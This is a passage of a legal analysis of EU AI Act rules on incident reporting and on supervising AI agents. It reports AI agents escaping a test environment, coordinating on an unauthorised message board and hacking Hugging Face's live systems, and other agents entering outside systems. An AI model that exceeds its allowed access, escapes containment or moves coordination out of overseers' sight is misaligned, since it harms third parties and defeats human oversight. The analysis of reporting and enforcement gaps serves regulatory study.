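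These arguments are convincing for the invoice agent, but weaker for B's agent. A fault in an agent with write access to an electricity company's servers can hurt people who have no contract with B, and the agent may not be high-risk if it doesn't perform a safety function. A narrower duty could apply to agents that can change systems in critical infrastructure, whatever their stated purpose. B would test the finished agent, C would try it on a copy of its own systems, and both would tell A about failures that seem to come from the model. This would require amending the Act, because the Commission's guidelines can clarify who is a provider under Article 25 but can't add a testing duty for systems the Act doesn't classify as high-risk.

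## Reporting a serious incident caused by an agent

No one is required to test most agents in the setting where they will be used, so the authorities will learn of some dangerous failures only through incident reports. Article 55(1)(c) requires Company A, as the provider of a systemic-risk model, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

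### A duty for model providers, a definition for systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a death or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
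- serious harm to property or the environment.

On this definition, only a system can have a serious incident. A's duty therefore concerns failures of products that other companies built and that A may never have seen. This makes sense because A can correct a flaw in the model for all its customers at once. But A will often hear about the failure second-hand, if at all.

The definition also doesn't specify how the model must be involved. Suppose a bug in Company B's scaffold sends a harmless command to the wrong server at Company C and destroys valuable equipment. B's agent has malfunctioned, although the model worked correctly. Read literally, Article 55(1)(c) might require A to report this. The Code of Practice sensibly limits its deadlines to cases where the involvement of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

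Points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1) refer to systemic risks, but point (c) refers only to serious incidents. A may therefore have to report a failure that it had no duty to test for, such as an agent deleting a database, if the harm to property is serious. This wider reading of point (c) seems better because A often can't tell whether a failure reveals a systemic risk until it has investigated, though A could object that Article 55 as a whole exists because of systemic risks.

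It is also unclear how severe harm must be to count as a serious incident. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized the Act's definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. For example, the Act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property.

### When Article 73 starts to apply

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins explains. If B's agent is high-risk, B would report the agent's failure to that authority while A reports the same event to the AI Office.

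The duties to report serious incidents under Article 73 and Article 55(1)(c) share a definition but have separate guidance. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, expressly excludes reports under Article 55(1)(c). According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a template for those reports on 4 November 2025, which follows the Code's list of required information.

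On its face, Article 73 may already apply. *Article 113, EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the provision before the Omnibus, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and none of its exceptions covers Article 73. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but Article 73 is in another chapter. However, Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk. Until those rules take effect, in December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, there are no providers of high-risk systems for Article 73 to bind.

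B could remain outside Article 73 for longer, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market would also cover this duty unless B significantly changes the agent's design.

### Commitment 9 of the Code

Signatories of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* carry out their Article 55(1)(c) obligations through Commitment 9, which covers finding and investigating incidents and reporting them on time.

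Measure 9.1 requires A to look for incidents in sources beyond its own servers, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A must also tell integrators, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to A or to the authorities. The measure doesn't oblige B or C to report anything to A.

Measure 9.2 lists what A must record and report, including the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and A's response. A must also provide a root-cause analysis. For an agent, this means describing the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. If A lacks some of this information, it must note this in its report.

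The initial report doesn't have to include the root-cause analysis, so A can't delay it until the investigation is over. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day A becomes aware that its model was involved. A has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Initial report within | Named in Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
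| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

Until an incident is resolved, A must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The final report, with the root-cause analysis, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code allows A to miss these dates in exceptional circumstances. A must keep the records for at least five years.

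The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) doesn't mention such breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own terms. On a strict reading, the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms in the Act, so it would shorten the deadline for some incidents without making any others reportable. If someone stole A's model weights, A might not have to report the theft until somebody used them to do damage, although a warning would be most useful before then.

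On a looser reading, the Code treats every serious breach as a serious incident. This reading fits the Code's purpose, and a cautious signatory would follow it. But the Commission would have trouble fining A under Article 55 for failing to report something outside the Act's definition. A company that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by its four deadlines and only has to report without undue delay.

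### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face raises questions under nearly all of these rules. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents broke into the platform's live systems, on 11–13 July according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. After an independent investigation, METR reported, also in August, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* ("EU demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic").

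#### Whether it was a serious incident

The agents, with their tools and scaffold, were clearly an AI system that had malfunctioned, but the harm is harder to classify. Nobody died, and a platform that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure like an electricity network. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI incident database entry, reports that no customer data was stolen. The remaining category is serious harm to property, which would apply only if compromised servers and the cost of repairing them counted as such harm.

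The OECD entry classifies the event as an incident, but this is weak evidence that it was a serious incident under the Act. The classification is machine-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It also uses the OECD's terms rather than the Act's, although the Commission's draft guidance aims to align the Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's work where possible.

The answer is easier under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, because a cyberattack on another company's live systems is clearly a serious cybersecurity breach. The lawyers Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be, which seems right for attacks that do less damage or involve only unreleased models.

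#### Whether the Act covered models under test

The main objection to a duty to report is that the agents were being tested, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason, and because Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market. He sees this as a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

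The argument is strong for an unreleased model, but two OpenAI models were involved. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to the other, an unreleased internal research model. OpenAI could therefore argue that the model on the market played only a small part. But the Code covers indirect involvement, and combining two models in a scaffold does not justify ignoring one of them.

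DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, the month of the attack. If the launch came after 13 July, both models were still pre-market when the agents broke in. Even so, OpenAI probably had a model on the market when it discovered the connection and had to decide whether to report. A court would have to decide whether the duty to report depends on the date of the break-in or the date of the discovery.

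The exemption also arguably ended when the agents left the test environment. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. "Testing in real-world conditions" most naturally describes a planned trial, and OpenAI hadn't planned to test its agents on Hugging Face. But the exemption makes sense only while a test affects nobody outside the laboratory.

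Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official similarly believes the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The article also reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable. The official's position is reasonable as policy, but the test in Article 2(8) is the kind of activity and its timing, not its effects. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a safer basis for a duty to report.

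OpenAI has weaker grounds to object under the Code. Commitment 9 applies throughout the model lifecycle, which includes development before release according to the Code's recitals. A signatory has therefore promised to report serious incidents that occur during testing, even if the Act doesn't require it. If a signatory doesn't report one, the AI Office can treat it as no longer following the Code, but the Office can't use the Code to create a legal duty that isn't in the Act.

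#### When the clock started

If the five-day limit applied, it ran from the day OpenAI became aware that its models were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report gives 20 July as the day OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Under the five-day limit, the initial report would have been due by 25 July.

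OpenAI arguably should have suspected its own agents when it read Hugging Face's disclosure. Even then, the deadline would have been 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the incident, so the exact start of the reporting period mattered little in this case. It would matter more if a company took months to connect an attack with its own agents, because the Code's reporting period doesn't start until the company knows. The duty to keep track of incidents is the main protection against a company that doesn't look for them. After the OpenAI case, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports.

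The Commission could not yet impose fines in July, but if OpenAI's incident was still unresolved in August, the Commission could enforce the duty for the later updates and the final report.

#### What the Commission received

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report of 31 July, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"), from September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The early briefing was therefore well timed, but outsiders can't tell whether it contained everything an initial report requires.

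News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki as their own notice board between 11 May and 2 July. Outside researchers counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, which both ABC Color and The Next Web connect with the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. The words ABC Color quotes don't specify which incident the report covered, which may explain the disagreement. Regnier declined to give the date of the report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

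Euractiv describes another case, in which the Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and said it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

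A narrow interpretation is easy to defend for the wiki and RubyGems. As The Next Web points out, nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki case, so no deadline obviously applies. The Code also covers near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories take near misses into account when they assess risks, but they don't have to report each one. The AI Office may still learn of near misses through incident reports, which should include any patterns the signatory finds that are probably connected with the serious incident. If OpenAI's monitoring connected the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face, its report on the attack should mention the wiki.

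By October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act in these cases, according to Hardwareluxx. In a speech on 14 October, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the AI Office's requests for information without naming companies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but these were also requests for facts and didn't settle how the testing exemption applies.

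Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing before release. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights. The comparison works well for the most capable models, since an agent under test can damage the same servers as one on the market. Independent investigation would also address a weakness in the present rules, under which the company that caused the incident supplies most of the evidence.

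### A power cut at Company C

OpenAI built and ran the Hugging Face agents and held their records, but still needed about a week after the attack to identify them. Suppose B's agent works overnight on software that C uses to control its network. The agent misreads a fault report and restarts several servers in the wrong order, and part of a city loses power for six hours.

Staff in C's control room learn of the incident first. The engineers see that servers have restarted, but the log may show only the name of a maintenance account that the agent shares with people. They will restore the power before they ask why it failed. When they suspect the agent, they contact B, whose scaffold has recorded the fault report, the commands and the results. B can see that A's model proposed the restarts. The requests also passed through A's servers, but nobody at A has a reason to look at them.

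The table shows who then has to report under the Act, assuming that A's model presents systemic risk.

| Company | Agent not high-risk, or rules not yet in force | High-risk agent under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| C | No duty | Informs B and the market surveillance authority |
| B | No duty | Reports to the market surveillance authority |
| A | Reports to the AI Office once it knows of the model's involvement | The same |

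In December 2026, A is therefore the only one of the three companies with a reporting duty under the Act, and it is the least likely to know what happened. C will probably have to report the power cut under other laws, such as the NIS2 Directive, but it might not name the agent's model in that report.

A's deadline depends on whether the disruption was "irreversible". Power returned after six hours, so A could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible and that the two-day limit doesn't apply. But if every disruption that eventually ends is reversible, hardly any power cut would count as irreversible. A might reasonably consider whether the failure destroyed equipment or caused other lasting damage to the network's operation. If the two-day limit doesn't apply, A would have ten days to report the death of a patient whose ventilator stopped, or fifteen days to report serious harm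 to property. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so A should use the shortest deadline that might apply.

#### Where the information can get lost

According to the Code's recitals, information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of it. In this example, that can happen at almost every step.

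C might blame a software fault and never mention the agent to B. If C asks B a week later, B may have deleted the agent's memory or changed the scaffold. Even if B finds the cause, it has no duty to tell A, and may hesitate if it fears that A will restrict its access or blame its prompts. B's contract with C may also prevent it from sharing details of an electricity network.

Suppose B writes to A, and the message reaches a support employee who treats it as a complaint about quality. The Code doesn't specify whether the employee's knowledge counts as A's. It probably should count, since Commitment 9 requires A to have suitable processes for tracking incidents. Otherwise, A could postpone its deadlines by keeping its support staff separate from its safety team.

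A also needs evidence for the root-cause analysis. If A kept the requests, it can examine what the model received and proposed, but not what C's servers did after the last command or whether an engineer ignored a warning on B's screen. If A deleted the requests because B insisted, it depends on B's logs. A may have updated the model since the power cut, so a new test could fail to reproduce the error. If the model had open weights, A would have no requests to examine.

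When B's agent is high-risk, information can also get lost between the authorities. According to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide, B reports to the authority of the Member State where the incident happened. B may tell that authority that the model caused the incident, while A tells the AI Office that the scaffold did. Each company has an incentive to blame the other's component, and each may believe its own account. The authorities would have to compare the reports and the logs behind them to find out who is right. If A never learned of the incident, the AI Office would have no report from A to compare.

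A could reduce these losses by using its contracts to require integrators to preserve logs after a serious failure, report the failure to a named contact within a day and pass the same requirements on to their customers. Measure 9.1 only requires A to make reporting easier. B might accept such a clause more readily if A promised to tell its integrators about serious incidents elsewhere that involved the same model.

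## Who can investigate the model, the system or both

If Companies A and B blame each other's components for the power cut, an investigator has to examine both the model and the scaffold to find out who is right, and the Act splits that job between different authorities.

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the obligations of model providers, and the AI Office does this on its behalf. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Digital Omnibus changed the supervision of some systems. It did not amend Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101, which contain the Commission's powers over models, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, *Digital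 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

The AI Office will usually start with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the Commission can request the documentation that A keeps under Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to assess A's compliance. The AI Office could ask which scaffold A used in its cyber tests, which tools A's own agent has, and what A knows about customers like B. It can't question B under Article 91, which applies only to model providers.

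The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* if A's answers aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must consult the AI Board first. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can match or exceed that of A's own employees. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses, which matters because some cyber capabilities appear only after tens of millions of tokens. It can also require A to switch off logging so that A can't watch the tests.

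Testers may also get to "inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with the model. The regulation doesn't define this phrase, but it most naturally includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and any memory that A stores. A tester could plant a false instruction in the memory and see whether the model follows it. If A runs search and code execution behind its API, testers will probably get access to those too. But Article 92 grants access to the model, and an implementing regulation can't widen the Act, so A could dispute a demand for the source code of a product that merely uses the model.

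The testers can't obtain B's scaffold, because B isn't the provider of the model. They can still write their own scaffold with a command line, or buy a subscription to B's agent like any other customer.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with A or another provider over at least the previous twelve months. Model providers pay for many external evaluations, so this could count against some of the most experienced testers.

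According to RGPD's online copy of *Article 93*, the Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigation of a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The first kind of request doesn't cover Article 55, so if A's only failing is that it tested its model with a poor scaffold, the Commission can't use it to make A repeat the test. To order mitigation, the Commission must first carry out its own evaluation and find a serious and substantiated concern. It will therefore have to test agents well itself before it can make A do much about them. A can shorten the process by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

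The Commission's power concerns the model, but a mitigation it requests may still affect a scaffold. The Commission could ask A to block certain commands in its own agent, or to stop serving customers who let agents run without supervision. It can't order B to add an approval step. But withdrawing the model would also stop B's agent, unless B could switch to another model.

The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to take interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, based on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the rules. Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict a model, which weakens the possible objection that the Act authorised the Commission to regulate only procedure.

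Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Before fining A, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to *Article 101*, another online copy of the article. Only model providers can receive these fines, but the Commission could fine A for breaching Article 55 if A ignored foreseeable tools in its evaluation. In that sense, Article 101 also covers the scaffold.

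| Power | A's own scaffold | B's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Yes, where relevant to A's duties as model provider | Only what A knows |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Probably, where it runs together with the model | No, though testers can imitate it |
| Measures (Article 93) | Possibly, as mitigation of a systemic risk | Only through A's control over access |
| Fines (Article 101) | For A's failure to assess or mitigate the risks | None for B |

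### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The AI Office also has powers over certain AI systems. Article 75(1), as amended by the Omnibus and shown in the European Commission's *Article 75*, makes it "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems. The first is systems based on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

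The first group has four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I;
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice in point 8 of Annex III.

Companies in the same group count together, so A can't change its supervisor by moving the agent into a subsidiary. If A buys B and B's agent runs on A's model, the AI Office will take over supervision of that agent unless an exception applies.

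For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and several more. Its officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to give access to its AI system, explain how the system works and retain the data needed for an assessment. Retaining that data would help with the problem of lost logs. Daily penalty payments can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. Article 101 has no daily penalty payments for model providers, and the rules on models don't provide for inspections of premises.

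The inspection power is useful only if the agent's maker keeps its records in Europe. If the maker is an American company with a sales office in Dublin, officials may find little there about how the agent works and will have to rely on orders for access and data.

Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects about a system only "for the purpose of this Regulation". Article 55 is part of the same regulation, so the Office can probably use evidence from an investigation of A's agent to assess whether A has met its duties for the model. A might reply that this would let the Office use an inspection to get around the narrower powers in Articles 91 and 92. The Office would then have to show that it really was investigating the agent when it collected the evidence.

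### When C uses A's own agent

Suppose A sells its maintenance agent directly to C, and the agent restarts C's servers in the wrong order. The AI Office supervises A's model under Article 88 and, unless an exception applies, the agent under Article 75. It can examine the model, the scaffold, the default permissions and A's logs, and compare what it finds with the tests A reported. This is the only arrangement that gives one authority internal access to the whole product.

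The AI Office supervises deployers of these agents only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group, so the national authority remains responsible for C. That authority would have to find out which servers C had let the agent access and whether anyone was monitoring it. National authorities have to cooperate with the AI Office, and under Article 75a they can carry out an inspection on its behalf.

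The AI Office could also find little to enforce. If the agent isn't high-risk, the Act has almost no rules on whether it restarts servers safely. The Office would have to look for a systemic risk under Article 55, and a misread fault report probably isn't one.

If A instead sells the agent for a safety function in the electricity network, which is a use listed in point 2 of Annex III, the national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises only the model. The national authority may well know more about power grids than the AI Office does, but no single authority can then investigate the whole product, even though a failure could do the most harm here.

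It isn't clear whether the AI Office keeps its authority over a general-purpose agent that A sells for almost any use. On the Commission's draft view, an agent can count as intended for high-risk uses if A doesn't consistently exclude them. If A says nothing about power grids, the AI Office might therefore lose authority over the whole agent. Applying the exception only to the agent's use in critical infrastructure would be more sensible, but Article 75 refers to systems, not uses, and doesn't settle the point.

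### When C uses B's agent

If C uses B's agent, which is built on A's model, the national authority supervises B and C, and the AI Office supervises A. If B's agent were part of a designated online platform, the AI Office would supervise the agent as well.

The national authority can act whether or not the agent is high-risk. *Article 74*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation to every AI system within the scope of the Act by treating each one as a product. The authority can therefore ask B for the scaffold's logs and ask C about the permissions it granted. It can also see that the model proposed the restarts, but it lacks a good view of the model itself, so it can't easily tell whether a careful scaffold would have prevented them or whether the model makes this mistake everywhere.

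There are three ways for the authority to learn more about the model.

First, the national authority can ask A for its technical documentation under Article 53(1)(a), including the evaluation results that B has no right to see. But if A refuses, the authority can't fine A, because only the Commission enforces Article 53.

The second way is Article 75(3). If the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, and it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. That is enough time if the answer is already in A's Model Report, but the deadline will be hard to meet if the Office first has to send A a request under Article 91 and A asks for more time.

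Article 75(3) also applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that make an agent like B's high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the authority can hardly use this route today. The remaining route is Article 88(2), which sets no deadline. It lets the authority ask the Commission to use its powers over models where necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own work.

The AI Office also needs information from national authorities. It can test A's model and ask A about the requests that came from B's agent, but, like A, it can't see what happened on C's servers. To reproduce the failure, its testers would need B's prompts and settings, either from the national authority or from B voluntarily. Article 75(1b) obliges national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office and assist it, but sets no deadline like the 30 days the AI Office has to send information to them.

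Article 75(2) comes closest to a joint investigation. If a national authority has good reason to think that a general-purpose AI system breaks the rules, and deployers can use that system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, the authority must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. B's agent might qualify because it can do much more than maintain software. But the evaluation is about compliance with the Act, so the two authorities could establish the cause of the blackout and still find no breach.

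### Complaints and alerts

The authorities may not know there is anything to investigate until someone tells them, through an incident report or another channel the Act provides.

B can complain about A. Under *Article 89*, an online copy of the provision, an integrator's complaint has to name a contact point at the model provider and set out the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026. Before closing proceedings it opened because of such a complaint, the Commission has to let the complainant comment. B might use the channel if A withheld information about the model's limitations, though a small company may hesitate to report a supplier its product depends on.

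C can't use this channel because it isn't an integrator. Anyone can use the complaints tool described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), but it covers only systems that the AI Office supervises and excludes model providers' duties. C could therefore use it to complain about A's own agent but not about A's model inside B's agent. C would take a complaint about B's agent to the national authority. The complaints tool requires people to identify themselves, but a separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people, such as engineers and contractors, who have a professional connection to a model provider or to a provider of a system that the AI Office supervises.

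The scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The AI Office can then use its powers over that model, including the power to evaluate it.

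The panel can issue alerts only about models, so it can't use one to report that B gives its agent too many permissions. It could issue one if it noticed that many agents on A's model were breaking out of their permissions. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. This might happen to a smaller developer's model that is strong only with a good scaffold.

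### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. One set of requests concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

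The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For systems under Article 75, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although it risks a fine if it answers wrongly. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests for models. The provider has to supply what the Commission asks for, so the requests were binding despite their title.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October. It says that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission did not name any of them. It also reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to copyright and training data. Mondaq's account fits better with the small number of companies that provide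 systemic-risk models. A request doesn't mean that the Commission has found an infringement.

Besides sending its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission has prepared to do more of its own testing. One lot of its tender for technical help covers evaluating agents, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. Such testing would let the AI Office check a provider's claims about agents with a scaffold that the provider didn't choose.

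Fines may not be the main tool in the first year. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines, as in the early enforcement of EU data protection law. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine. A restriction on A's model would affect B in much the same way, even if B had done nothing wrong.

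### Supervising agents that keep changing

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's institutions suit conventional AI better than agents. They criticise how the Act allocates monitoring and enforcement, its reliance on industry self-regulation, and the level of public resources behind it.

The procedures partly support the first criticism. If a national authority suspects that A's own agent breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to assess it, and the Office has up to four months just to decide whether to use its powers. By then, A may have changed the agent's tools and replaced the model, and C may have given the agent access to another part of the network. The investigators could then be studying a version of the agent that is no longer in use. An order to retain data can preserve the logs, but only from the day someone requests the order.

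Resources are a problem at both levels. The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 requiring adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual EU budget. Member States have to fund their own authorities, and their slow progress in setting these up was one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. An authority that investigates B's agent needs staff who can read thousands of tool calls and tell a model error from a scaffold error. Few people can do this, and AI companies pay them well.

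The Commission disagrees that it lacks the means. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the EU has sufficient tools for AI systems that get out of control and that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. She also pointed to the scientific panel. The implementing regulation answers part of the criticism. It provides for companies to share information in "real or near real-time" through an API, and lets the Commission define the method and duration. If the Commission used this provision with A, it could watch for changes in the model's behaviour between formal requests. The embedded evaluators that the Commission will discuss in January 2027 could serve the same purpose.

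Under Article 75a, the AI Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision, including staff and technical equipment, from a company that has not complied. This would help pay for long investigations, but the Office gets the money only after it has found an infringement, and only for systems that it supervises itself. This power does not help a national authority that has to find out what went wrong with B's agent.

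Real-time information has a similar limit. The regulation covers evaluations of models and proceedings against their providers, so a data feed would come from A. The feed might show every command that A's model proposed to B's agent, but it would not show which commands C's servers ran, or that C had removed the approval step the week before.
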